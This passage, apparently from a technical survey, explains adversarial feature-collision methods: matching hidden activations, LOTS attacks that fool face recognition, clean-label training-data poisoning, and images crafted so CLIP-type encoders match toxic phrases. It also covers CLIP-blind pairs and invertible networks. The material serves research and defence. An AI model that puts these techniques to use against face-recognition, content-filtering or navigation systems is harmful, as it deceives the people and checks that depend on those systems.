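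For each representation image, they found the 20 natural images with the most similar activations and randomly chose 15 as a reference set. They used the other five as examples of close neighbours and the 41st to 50th nearest images as examples of distant ones. For the first test, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the reference set using probabilistic principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the points vary most. They then shifted the distribution's centre to the representation image and compared the altered image's likelihood under it with those of the close and distant neighbours.

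The second test needed no assumption about the shape of the cloud of points. For each reference point $x_i$ (here a vector of activations), they compared the direction from the representation image $g$ to $x_i$ with the direction from the point under test, $z$, to $x_i$, and averaged the cosines of the angles between them:

$$\Omega(z, g) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} \frac{(x_i - z)\cdot(x_i - g)}{\|x_i - z\|\,\|x_i - g\|}$$

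A value of 1 means that the directions from $z$ to the reference points are the same as those from $g$. From a point far outside the cloud, the reference points would all lie in nearly the same direction, so that point would score lower.

The altered images passed both tests at both layers. The first test gave similar results whether the representation image came from the training or the validation set, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the network having been trained on that photograph. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the altered images' activations were "inliers" among those of natural images.

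However, both tests favour the altered images. The Gaussian is centred on the representation image, so any point close enough to it scores well, and $\Omega$ also approaches 1 as $z$ approaches $g$. The search had already brought the altered image's activations close to those of $g$. The tests also show that the remaining mismatch was no more unusual than the differences between natural neighbours. A detector trained specifically on altered images might still find a regularity in that mismatch.

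Sabour and colleagues also checked where in the network the match arose by reconstructing pictures from individual layers' activations, using a method by Mahendran and Vedaldi. When they had matched a high layer, reconstructions from lower layers still looked more like the appearance image, and those from higher layers looked like the representation image. When they had matched C3, the reconstruction from C3 itself was a mixture of the two. So when FC7 is matched, the early layers still respond to much of the terrier, and the later layers turn the small difference in pixels into a large difference in activations.

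### Label-only attacks use different units

An ordinary attack on the label also makes the terrier a "goose", and one might suspect that it produces goose-like activations as a by-product. To find out, Sabour and colleagues made a second set of images with the method that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2014. That method looks for the smallest change $\varepsilon$ that makes the network choose a wrong label $\ell$, by minimising

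$$\text{loss}\big(f(a + \varepsilon), \ell\big) + c\,\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

with a suitable constant $c$. The loss measures how far the classifier $f$ is from choosing $\ell$.

The label-only attacks moved images into the region that the network labels "goose", but the resulting activations had no close natural neighbour. The isolation rank of the feature-matched images agreed well with that of their nearest neighbours, while that of the label-only images did not. The label-only images also fit the Gaussian poorly, even though Sabour and colleagues centred it on each image's nearest neighbour.

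In the third comparison, Sabour and colleagues measured how many active units the original and altered photographs shared. For each layer, they divided the number of ReLU units active for both photographs by the number active for at least one. The feature-matched images shared fewer active units with their originals than the label-only images did. A label-only attack mostly changes how strongly units already active for the terrier respond, whereas feature matching switches many of them off and turns others on.

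### A linear network is not enough

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the network being too linear. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixel values with weights $w_j$. If we change every pixel value by $\delta$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by

$$\delta \sum_j |w_j|$$

Each change is invisible, but with 150,000 pixel values the sum can be very large.

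If this explained feature matching too, one could replace the network by its linear approximation at the appearance image and still find good matches. Sabour and colleagues tried it. With $J_a$ the Jacobian at the appearance image, they minimised

$$\big\|F_k(a) + J_a(x - a) - F_k(r)\big\|_2^2$$

under the same bound on the pixels, and then measured the result in the real network. The activations came no closer than about 80 per cent of the original distance. The full search reduced the distance to 50 per cent or less at every layer down to the second convolutional one.

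Part of the gap follows from how ReLU units work. A linear approximation at the terrier treats every unit that is off as permanently off, because a small enough change to the image leaves its output at zero. The approximation therefore cannot turn on units that are on for the goose but off for the terrier. Suppose such units account for 64 per cent of the squared distance between the two photographs' activations. Then the linearised mismatch cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.64} = 80$ per cent of the original distance, however loose the bound. The 64 per cent figure is only illustrative, but feature matching did change which units were active, so some such barrier must exist.

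The experiment is evidence against the simplest linear explanation, in which a single linear approximation of the network at the original photograph accounts for the whole effect. The network could still be nearly linear within each of many regions, because the full search computes a new gradient at each step and may pass through several of them. Sabour and colleagues conclude only that linearity may not explain their images.

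### Random weights, handwritten digits and fine-tuned networks

Another possibility is that training causes the problem, for example by teaching the network to rely on a few fragile details. Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet's weights with random ones and repeated the search. The distance ratios were almost the same as in the trained network at FC7 and somewhat larger at the second convolutional layer. They took these results as a sign that the network's structure may be responsible.

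The search also succeeds on a random network, which has learned nothing about terriers or geese and so cannot have learned to ignore what distinguishes them. Success on a trained network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training taught the network to discard the terrier's features. The experiment does not rule out an effect of training, and adversarial training, which a later section covers, is the obvious case to examine.

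The method did not always work. Sabour and colleagues reported trouble with small pictures and handwritten digits. They succeeded with some of these images, but for others they had to loosen the pixel bound until traces of the representation image became visible. The dimension count offers one possible reason. For a random layer of 500 units and a digit of 784 pixels, the formula from the previous section gives a necessary change of

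$$\sqrt{\frac{500}{784}} \approx 80 \text{ per cent}$$

of the distance between the two digits, compared with 16 per cent for FC7 and a CaffeNet-sized photograph. Li and Short could hide one digit in another because their first layer had only 32 units, and because they dimmed the hidden digit. Digits also have large areas of plain background, where people notice small changes more easily than in fur or grass.

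The other failure involved a CaffeNet trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Flickr Style, a collection of photographs sorted by visual style. Matching the class scores still worked, but at FC7 the search often stopped before the activations were close to those of the representation image. Sabour and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning had distorted FC7 so much that Euclidean distance there no longer usefully measured similarity between images. This explanation is plausible but untested. They didn't pursue these failures, so we do not know whether the cause lies in the networks, the images or the optimizer. They named the depth of the network, the size of the image area to which each unit responds, and the kind of images as possible factors.

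### LOTS: small steps until the match is good enough

L-BFGS-B takes a lot of computation, so later versions of the method replaced it with simpler steps. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a software version in which the user sets the layer, the step size and the number of steps.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, developed a version for face recognition. Many such systems store a vector of activations for each person instead of using the network's class labels, and accept a new photograph if its activations are close enough to the stored ones. An attack on the activations can therefore be applied to people outside the network's training classes, unlike an attack that needs a target class.

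LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis) starts from the appearance image and computes the gradient of half the squared distance between the image's activations and a target vector $t$. It divides this gradient by its largest entry, so that no pixel value changes by more than one level per step, then subtracts the result from the image and clips the values to the range from 0 to 255. Since image files store whole numbers, LOTS rounds a copy of the image and tests whether the copy is close enough to the target or has the desired label. If neither holds, it continues from the unrounded image so that small changes can accumulate.

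The target can be the activations of a single photograph or any other vector. In the main experiment, Rozsa and colleagues used the average activations of up to 50 photographs of a person at the FC7 layer of VGG Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 people. They chose twelve photographs of different celebrities and tried to match each one to every other person in the data set, a total of more than 31,000 attempts. They counted an attempt as successful if the distance to the target fell within the threshold at which the system would wrongly accept one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. They limited LOTS to 500 steps per attempt.

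LOTS reached every target in the systems that compare activations, whether they used Euclidean distance or the angle between the vectors. When the goal was to make the full network choose the target's label, it failed for 41 to 45 people per starting photograph, so its success rate was just over 98 per cent. Rozsa and colleagues measured how well the altered faces kept their appearance by aligning each with its original and computing the SSIM, where 1 means identical. The averages were mostly between 0.96 and 0.99 for attacks on the full network, and generally higher for the systems that compare activations.

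They concluded that systems based on activations are easier to fool. This depends partly on where the designer sets the threshold, since a stricter one would have required a closer match and probably more visible changes. The experiment does show that a face can be matched to an average over many photographs, which no single image produced, as well as to one particular photograph.

A second paper, *Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017), used LOTS to attack a defence called Openmax. Openmax replaces the softmax at the end of a network and adds the option "unknown". It compares an image's logits with the average logits of each class, and can reject an image that is too far from all of them. On GoogLeNet, Openmax resisted better than softmax when LOTS aimed at an artificial vector, with a value of 100 for the wrong class and −100 for the others. The advantage disappeared when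 LOTS aimed at the class averages that Openmax uses, because the altered images then had logits that Openmax treats as normal.

### A penalty in place of a bound

Instead of forbidding large changes, one can charge for them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this form to make images that corrupt a classifier when someone adds them to its training data. They call the construction a "feature collision". With $F$ now the activations of the layer just before the final one, the problem is

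$$\min_x \; \|F(x) - F(r)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - a\|_2^2$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of changing the appearance image. A large value keeps the picture nearly intact and a small one favours the match. Their algorithm alternates between the two terms. It first takes a gradient step of size $\lambda$ towards the representation image's activations, which gives $\hat{x}$, and then pulls the pixels part of the way back:

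$$x = \frac{\hat{x} + \lambda\beta\, a}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

This is a weighted average of the new image and the original.

The penalty has a consequence that the pixel bound does not. At a minimum the gradients of the two terms must cancel, so if the image has changed at all, the mismatch in the activations cannot be zero. For a linear network we can say exactly how much remains. Along a direction that the matrix stretches by a factor $\sigma$, the solution closes a share

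$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \beta}$$

of the gap. It nearly completes the match where the network responds strongly to changes in the image, and hardly attempts it where the response is weak. Shafahi and colleagues stopped once the two activation vectors were within 3 units of each other, a threshold based on the smallest distance between any two of their training images. They also tried a hard limit in place of the penalty, and set it at only 2 levels out of 255.

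### All 1,000 logits, with no limit on the pixels

Jacobsen and colleagues dropped the restriction on the image altogether. They wanted to know whether the collisions in their fully invertible network also occur in a standard one, and chose a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. Given the logits $F(r)$ of one photograph, they started from other images and minimised the average squared difference over all the logits:

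$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\big(F(x)_k - F(r)_k\big)^2$$

The optimization ran for 3,000 steps using Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, with a learning rate of 0.01.

These settings place no practical limit on how far the image can move. Adam changes each variable by roughly the learning rate per step, so 3,000 steps could add up to about 30 units, while the network's input pixel values span fewer than 5. Even so, the published examples still look like their starting images, and their logits approximately match those of unrelated photographs. The most likely reason is that a good match lies near the starting image. Jacobsen and colleagues present examples here but no success rate, which shows that such collisions exist in a ResNet-152 but not how often the search finds them.

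They describe the method as equivalent to that of Sabour and colleagues. Both methods minimise the same kind of distance, but matching only the logits supports a weaker claim than matching the features at FC7.

| Method | What it matches | Limit on changes to the appearance image | When the search ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | one image's activations at a hidden layer | no pixel value moves by more than $\delta$, usually 10 of 255 | when no better image turns up, or after a set number of iterations (500 for the neighbour table) |
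| Rozsa and colleagues (LOTS) | any chosen vector at any layer | none beyond the range of valid pixel values | when the match passes a threshold or the label is right, or after 500 steps |
| Shafahi and colleagues | one image's activations just before the final layer | a penalty that grows with the squared change | when the activations are within 3 units, or after a set number of steps |
| Jacobsen and colleagues (ResNet-152) | all 1,000 logits of one image | none | after 3,000 steps |

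The methods fail in different ways because they constrain different things. A hard pixel bound keeps the picture close to the original, but a failed run leaves the activations too far apart. LOTS always achieves the specified match or label if it stops before its step limit, but it may visibly distort the picture. The 95 per cent that Sabour and colleagues report for CaffeNet and the 98 per cent that Rozsa and colleagues report for VGG Face are therefore not comparable. Sabour and colleagues measured the share of images that took the other photograph's label with no pixel value changed by more than 10 levels, while Rozsa and colleagues measured the share that took the chosen label within 500 steps, however much the pixels changed.

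## Collisions in vision transformers and image–text encoders

The networks in the previous section were convolutional classifiers, most of them from 2012 to 2015. Many current systems process images with a vision transformer instead, and often use its internal vector rather than a label. Feature matching works on vision transformers too. Researchers have also found pairs of unaltered photographs that people can easily tell apart but that CLIP, a widely used image–text encoder, represents almost identically.

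### Why one vector is enough

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. Each layer updates every patch's vector with a weighted sum of information from the others, a step called self-attention. After many layers, the network condenses the result into a single vector, the image's embedding.

CLIP (contrastive language–image pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, combines an image encoder with a text encoder whose vectors have the same length. Training on captioned pictures pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. According to *FineViT* (2026), the later encoder SigLIP scores each picture–caption pair separately during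 training, and SigLIP2 adds training tasks that make the encoder retain local detail.

CLIP can classify a picture without further training. In the simplest version, a program embeds the candidate labels as text, takes the dot product of each label's embedding with the picture's embedding as that label's logit, and applies softmax. The result depends on the picture only through its embedding, so if an altered picture of a terrier has exactly the same embedding as a picture of a goose, both get the same probabilities for any list of labels. A search engine, a content filter or any other program that uses only the embedding will also treat the two pictures identically.

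This holds only if the match is exact and the program reads only this one vector. LLaVA, an open model that joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model, reads a separate vector for each patch. Two pictures can have the same summary embedding but different patch vectors.

### One photograph matched to another

Salman and colleagues minimised the same squared distance as Sabour and colleagues, but used plain gradient descent and put no bound on the pixels. They worked mainly with ImageBind, a model that embeds pictures, text and other kinds of data in a common space. Its image encoder is a CLIP-type transformer with 630 million parameters that turns each picture into 1,024 numbers. The search took about 25,000 iterations at a learning rate of 0.001, or about 3,000 at 0.09.

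They then ran ImageBind's own unmodified classifier on the resulting images. It classified photographs of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda or a zebra, depending on the representation image. In another set, pictures of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry all received the same label as a photograph of a boy holding a tench. The method also worked on three smaller CLIP encoders and on five kinds of vision transformer trained without captions (BEiT, DeiT, Swin, ViTMAE and ViTMSN).

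The alterations were so faint that Salman and colleagues multiplied them by 50 to make them visible in print. In the run they plot, the cosine similarity rises steadily while the average pixel change stays very small. They report success on every pair they tried, but give no average similarity or pixel change across pairs. Their results show that near-collisions exist in many transformers, but not how close the match typically is.

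They also measured how fast the embedding changes as the picture changes in different directions. It changed about 100 times as fast along the directions the search chose as along random directions, and about 10,000 times as fast as along directions in the null space of the Jacobian. Random noise of the same strength would therefore barely affect the embedding. When they gradually blended an original picture into its altered version, the similarity changed roughly linearly. This seems more linear than CaffeNet, where a linear approximation fell well short of a match. But a smooth path between two known images does not show that a linear approximation at the first could have found the second.

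Salman and colleagues suggest that such collisions exist because transformers can give two inputs similar embeddings without the inputs being aligned with each other. That can't be the whole explanation, since convolutional networks have the same weakness, even with random weights.

### Any picture, any phrase

In an image–text encoder, the target of the search can be a phrase instead of a photograph. *Unaligning Everything* replaces the representation image's embedding with that of a text and otherwise uses the same method. Its main test used 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens (words or parts of words). Every attempt succeeded, meaning that ImageBind's classifier chose the intended comment. This criterion is weaker than requiring the two embeddings to coincide, because the comment only has to score higher than the other candidates. In another demonstration, photographs of a stop sign,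 a road intersection, a bridge, a building and a tunnel were all classified as a "speed limit 70" sign.

The paper gives the size of the change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of the average squared change. The averages were between 43 and 47 decibels, or a root mean square change of about 1.1 to 1.8 grey levels out of 255. The largest change to any single value in a picture averaged 9 per cent of the pixel range (about 23 levels) for one-token comments and 3 per cent for three-token comments. Sabour and colleagues usually limited this largest change to 10 levels.

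The altered pictures are fragile, so *Unaligning Everything* proposes detecting them by adding random noise and checking whether the label changes. This test works only if the search that produced the picture did not also optimise it to withstand noise.

A picture optimised to match a phrase can score higher than genuine examples, because no ordinary photograph's embedding comes very close to a phrase's. In CLIP-type encoders, pictures and texts form two separate clusters, as *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) describes. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that once a photograph contains more than six to eight objects, its embedding is about as close to the objects' names as the embedding of random noise is. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* reports that, in current encoders, sparse edits to a blank canvas produced pictures with no recognisable content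 that scored above natural examples of the target. A search engine that ranks pictures by similarity alone would list these unrecognisable pictures first.

The weakness also affects systems that act on camera images. *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (2024) applies embedding matching to navigation software that relies on an image–text encoder.

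### Photographs that nobody altered

An optimizer generated all of these pictures, and it may reach inputs that no camera would produce. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) instead searched existing photographs from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. They embedded each image with CLIP and with DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without text. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them "CLIP-blind pairs".

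They then looked for the visible details that CLIP had missed and wrote simple questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing between two options would score 25 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 38.7 per cent and LLaVA-1.5 24.7 per cent. Four volunteers answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly, which means they got at least about 91 per cent of the pairs right, since each mistake could lose them at most one pair.

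A model can also score well below the guessing rate. If it computed exactly the same thing for both pictures and always gave its most probable answer, it would give the same answer to the same question about both. Whenever the correct answers were opposite, it would get one right and one wrong, and so score zero for the pair. The original LLaVA scored 5.5 per cent, close to this extreme.

CLIP-blind pairs show that an encoder can give visibly different pictures similar embeddings without an adversary, which optimised pairs cannot show. They do not measure how often this happens, because Tong and colleagues picked the most similar pairs from large collections and wrote questions about the details CLIP had missed. Unlike the terrier and the goose, two pictures of the same dog breed facing opposite ways have the same ImageNet label, so they count as a collision only when the question is about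 direction. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.95, the embeddings are 18 degrees apart.

GPT-4V's score dates from autumn 2023, so it doesn't indicate how well the chat models of 2026 would do. More recent papers have used these pairs mainly to test encoders. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) gives one of the few results for complete multimodal models, a score of 31.3 per cent for a model that uses un²CLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to capture more detail.

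### The encoder or the language model?

A chat model may fail a question about a CLIP-blind pair because its encoder lost the detail or because its language model did not use it. Tong and colleagues argue that the encoder is an important cause. They sorted the questions into nine kinds, including direction, counting and viewpoint, and compared each chat model's score on each kind with CLIP's. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP encoders, but only 0.31 for GPT-4V. These figures are imprecise because each is based on only nine data points.

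They obtained more direct evidence by changing the visual input. When they trained LLaVA with patch vectors from both CLIP and DINOv2, its MMVP score rose from 5.5 to 16.7 per cent. This also doubled the number of patch vectors from 256 to 512, but increasing the resolution alone, which gave 576 vectors, raised the score only to 6.0 per cent. At the higher resolution, combining the features raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.7 to 31.3 per cent. The choice of encoder matters, but even the improved LLaVA-1.5 failed more than two thirds of the pairs.

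The remaining failures may have other causes. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research that traces some perceptual errors to the language model even when the encoder's output is adequate. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) argues that a chat model using the same image encoder as CLIP can pick up details that CLIP's own image–text comparison misses. The chat model can do this because it has the patch vectors and a trained language model to interpret them.

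A high similarity also can't prove that a detail is gone. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Interface Aliases* that if two pictures reach a model as even slightly different numbers, some program could tell them apart. CLIP-blind pairs therefore show that CLIP gives certain details very little weight, not that it has erased them.

### Newer encoders on the same pairs

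Tong and colleagues made a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test encoders without a chat model. It has 15 pairs of pictures for each of the nine kinds of detail, with a short description of each picture. An encoder gets a pair right if it matches both pictures to their descriptions. The table gives some of the results for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Pairs correct |
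|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 986 | 25.2% |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE-14+ | 5,045 | 33.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-SO-14 | 877 | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 986 | 39.3% |

Size alone does not explain the differences, since the largest encoder came third. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine kinds, colour and the state of an object. With 135 pairs, one pair changes the score by 0.74 percentage points, so small gaps mean little. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports 18.5 per cent for the OpenAI encoder in the first row, one pair fewer than that row shows. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports 39.26 per cent for SigLIP and warns against interpreting single categories, where one pair changes the score by 6.67 points.

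Several groups have retrained CLIP to retain more detail. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) aligned its embeddings with those of DINOv2, while *un$^2$CLIP* (2025) used feedback from an image generator. Both report higher scores on MMVP-VLM, so further training can recover some of that detail. But the benchmark contains pairs that the original CLIP confused. A retrained encoder may confuse other pairs, and finding them would require a new search.

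Most of this evidence concerns CLIP, which is no longer the strongest encoder. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks versions of SigLIP2 highest and OpenAI's CLIP 25th at best. The evidence on natural pairs is less direct for newer models. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) compared medical images of typical and atypical anatomy in the encoder of Qwen3-VL 8B. The closest typical–atypical pair was usually closer than the median pair of typical images. This is a weak test, because the closest of many pairs will often be closer than a median pair. The paper also averages the vectors of all patches, which dilutes small details such as an extra finger.

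*Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether similarity can identify which of four views of a scene contradicts the others, by picking the view whose embedding is least similar to the rest. On 1,000 questions, this method identified the contradictory view 19.0 to 21.7 per cent of the time across nine CLIP encoders, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Presumably a change of camera angle often altered the embedding more than the contradiction did.

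*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* found that in SigLIP and SigLIP2, some pictures of different classes have more similar embeddings than many pictures of the same class, and describes this as desirable in a general-purpose encoder. An embedding that also records pose and background may well place a cat on a sofa closer to a dog on the same sofa than to a cat in a field.

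### From one encoder to another

Salman and colleagues ran a separate search for each encoder, and neither they nor *Unaligning Everything* tested whether images made for one encoder also work on another. In older experiments on convolutional networks, other networks seldom assigned the copied label, which gives some reason to expect weak transfer between encoders.

Some natural pairs that collide in one image–text encoder also collide in others. Tong and colleagues selected their pairs with one CLIP encoder, but DFN and SigLIP also failed about 60 per cent of the pairs in MMVP-VLM. Some of these failures may come from the text encoders, since the test requires matching pictures to descriptions. Not all vision transformers confuse these images, since the original CLIP-blind pairs were chosen to be ones that DINOv2 separates.

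A collision that arises before the encoder carries over completely to any encoder that uses the same preprocessing. Most systems first shrink an image to a fixed size, and this step has its own null space, the set of changes that don't affect the shrunken image. Cakiroglu and colleagues looked for visible changes in this null space. Pixel values are whole numbers, and rounding an ordinary null-space vector makes the shrunken images differ, so they searched for whole-number vectors.

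For the common bicubic filter at half size, one such vector is $(1, -3, 3, -1)$. Each column of the smaller picture is a weighted sum of eight neighbouring columns, with weights of $-3, -9, 29, 111, 111, 29, -9, -3$, all divided by 256. If the four changed columns fall in the middle of the eight, their contributions cancel:

$$29\cdot 1 - 111\cdot 3 + 111\cdot 3 - 29\cdot 1 = 0$$

If they are the first four, the sum is $-3 + 27 + 87 - 111 = 0$, and the other overlaps cancel too. Adding any whole-number multiple of the pattern to several rows can therefore draw a mark that vanishes when the picture is shrunk. In one example, a picture for a counting problem has three marks and its partner has two, but the shrunken versions are bit-for-bit identical.

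Cakiroglu and colleagues made 45 such pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B, and every pair matched exactly. In the 18 pairs whose scores they could compare, the scores were identical. No encoder that follows the same resizing step could tell the two pictures apart, because it receives the same numbers for both. The method worked for 17 of the 20 bicubic configurations they examined, all with whole-number reduction ratios, but photographs are rarely a suitable size. When the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to fit, they obtained 48 exact pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight.

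## Exact collisions by inverting the network

Feature matching searches for an image whose activations come close to chosen values. If a network can run backwards, we can instead choose an output and directly compute the image that produces it. The logits then match exactly, apart from rounding error.

A network can run backwards if every possible output comes from exactly one input. *MintNet* (2019) explains that a continuous function can only meet this condition if it has as many output values as input values. A network that maps 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 logits therefore cannot be invertible. Invertible classifiers instead compute 150,528 output values and use only part of that information to choose the label. *MintNet* also points out that a chain of invertible layers is itself invertible, because we can undo the layers one at a time, from the last back to the first.

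### Layers that run backwards

The ReLU function and pooling both lose information, but a *coupling block* can use them without losing any. It splits its input into two halves, $u$ and $v$, passes $v$ on as it is, and adds a function of $v$ to $u$:

$$u' = u + t(v), \qquad v' = v$$

To undo the block, we subtract what it added:

$$v = v', \qquad u = u' - t(v')$$

The function $t$ can be a stack of convolutions and ReLUs that discards most of its input. The inverse still has $v$, so it can recompute $t(v)$ and doesn't need to invert $t$. Each block changes only half of the values, so the next block swaps the two halves.

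The block above is additive. An affine coupling block also multiplies each entry of $u$ by a number that depends on $v$:

$$u' = s(v) \odot u + t(v)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The inverse subtracts $t(v)$ and divides by $s(v)$, which must never be zero.

Classifiers also reduce the resolution of the image from stage to stage. An invertible network does this by rearranging values. It takes each square of 2 by 2 positions and stacks the four values at a single position, as four channels (a channel is one grid of values, and a colour photograph has three). A photograph of 224 by 224 positions and 3 channels becomes 112 by 112 positions and 12 channels. After five such steps, there are 7 by 7 positions and 3,072 channels, which hold 150,528 values, the same number as the original photograph.

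### A collision in two numbers

Take an "image" that consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a network that consists of one coupling block:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2^2, \qquad z_2 = x_2$$

Its inverse is $x_2 = z_2$ and $x_1 = z_1 - z_2^2$. Squaring loses the sign of $x_2$, but the sign can be recovered from $z_2$, which equals $x_2$.

Let $z_1$ be the only logit. The classifier answers "goose" if $z_1$ is positive and "terrier" if it is negative. The oracle answers "terrier" if $x_2$ is above one half and "goose" otherwise. Our representation image is $(2, 0)$, which the network maps to $(2, 0)$, and our appearance image is $(-5, 1)$, which it maps to $(-4, 1)$. The classifier labels both images correctly.

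Now combine the logit of the representation image, 2, with the other output of the appearance image, 1. The inverse turns $(2, 1)$ into

$$x_2 = 1, \qquad x_1 = 2 - 1^2 = 1$$

Running $(1, 1)$ forwards gives $z_1 = 1 + 1^2 = 2$, the same logit as for $(2, 0)$. The classifier labels $(1, 1)$ "goose" although the oracle's label is "terrier", so the two images collide.

The algebra guarantees the logit but not the collision. If the oracle instead labeled images by the sign of $x_1$, both original images would keep their labels, but $(1, 1)$ would be a goose and the classifier would be right.

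### From i-RevNet to the fully invertible RevNet

In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built ImageNet classifiers out of coupling blocks. They started from RevNet, which used coupling blocks to save memory during training, and replaced the steps that lose information, such as max pooling, with invertible rearrangements.

They trained two versions. The larger one has 181 million parameters and adds channels of zeros to the input. Its top-1 error was 24.7 per cent, meaning that its highest-scoring class was wrong for that share of the validation photographs. A ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters had the same error. The smaller version has 29 million parameters, keeps the number of values constant, and had an error of 26.7 per cent.

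The smaller network is better suited to making collisions by combining parts of two outputs, because each of its possible outputs belongs to exactly one image. The larger network also gives every image a different output, but it has more output values than input values, so most possible outputs belong to no image. Combining parts of two outputs would therefore usually give an output that no image produces.

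The networks of Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon classify well but discard no information until the final step. This counts against the belief, once held by many researchers, that a network must gradually discard irrelevant information to classify well. However, an invertible network can respond more strongly to some changes than to others. At a typical photograph, the 1,000 largest singular values of the smaller network's Jacobian accounted for 80 per cent of the sum of squares, and the 10,000 largest for 97 per cent. Most of the 150,528 directions therefore affect the output only weakly, though none has exactly zero effect.

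The final step of i-RevNet is still an obstacle to an exact calculation. After the last coupling block, the network averages each channel over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes the logits as weighted sums. The input to these operations contains all the information they discard, but mixed with the information they use.

Jacobsen and colleagues removed this step in their *fully invertible RevNet*. The network $F$ has as many outputs as inputs, and a fixed set of these outputs are the logits, without any further weights:

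$$F(x) = (z_s, z_n)$$

The classifier applies softmax to the logits $z_s$ and ignores the *nuisance variables* $z_n$. For a 224 by 224 photograph and 1,000 classes, there are 149,528 nuisance variables. The surface of images with the same logits has the same number of dimensions, so the nuisance variables act as coordinates on it.

For ImageNet, the researchers also replaced average pooling, which helps make ordinary ResNets less sensitive to where an object appears in the picture. They used the discrete cosine transform, which converts a grid of numbers into the same number of coefficients. One coefficient is proportional to the grid's average, and the others record how the values vary across it. A 7 by 7 grid becomes one average and 48 other coefficients, and the reverse transform recovers the grid. The network takes its logits from the low-frequency coefficients, which are in effect the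 averages, and leaves the rest among the nuisance variables.

The fully invertible RevNet was a serious classifier by the standards of 2018, but not one of the best. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was 29.50 per cent, against 30.43 per cent for ResNet-18 and 24.70 per cent for ResNet-50. Jacobsen and colleagues call this roughly on par with the others, though it is almost five percentage points worse than ResNet-50 and 2.8 points worse than the smaller i-RevNet.

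### Metameric sampling

With such a network, a collision takes four steps:

1. Run the representation image $r$ forwards and keep its logits, $z_s(r)$.
2. Run the appearance image $a$ forwards and keep its nuisance variables, $z_n(a)$.
3. Join the two into one output vector.
4. Run the network backwards on this vector.

The result is

$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(r),\, z_n(a)\big)$$

Jacobsen and colleagues call the procedure *metameric sampling* and its result a logit metamer. Running $x^*$ forwards through the network gives back the vector we assembled in step 3, so all 1,000 logits equal those of the representation image. This holds for any pair of images.

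In the linear case, the combined image was the closest to the terrier of all images with the goose's output. Metameric sampling does not guarantee this, so a metamer can differ from its appearance image by far more than is needed to match the output. In the two-number example, the metamer $(1, 1)$ lies 6 units from the appearance image $(-5, 1)$, while $(-4.76,\, 2.6)$ has the same logit of 2 and lies only about 1.6 units away.

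### Spheres, digits and photographs

Jacobsen and colleagues first tested the method on the two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. They trained a fully invertible network of four additive coupling blocks on 500,000 points, and it classified all 100,000 new points correctly.

They then drew the classifier's decisions on two flat slices through the 100-dimensional space. The first slice passed through two random data points and showed nothing unusual. The second passed through a data point and its metamer, and it contained a direction in which one could move from the inner sphere to the outer without changing the classifier's decision. Unlike the earlier blind spot, which was chosen by hand, this one arose from training, in a network with perfect test accuracy.

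On MNIST, a convolutional version of the network misclassified 0.39 per cent of the test digits. Its metamers looked like the digits that supplied the nuisance variables, whatever the ten logits were. The researchers also showed how one digit turns into another. They held the logits of the representation image fixed and moved the nuisance variables in a straight line towards those of the appearance image:

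$$x(\tau) = F^{-1}\big(z_s(r),\; (1-\tau)\,z_n(r) + \tau\, z_n(a)\big), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

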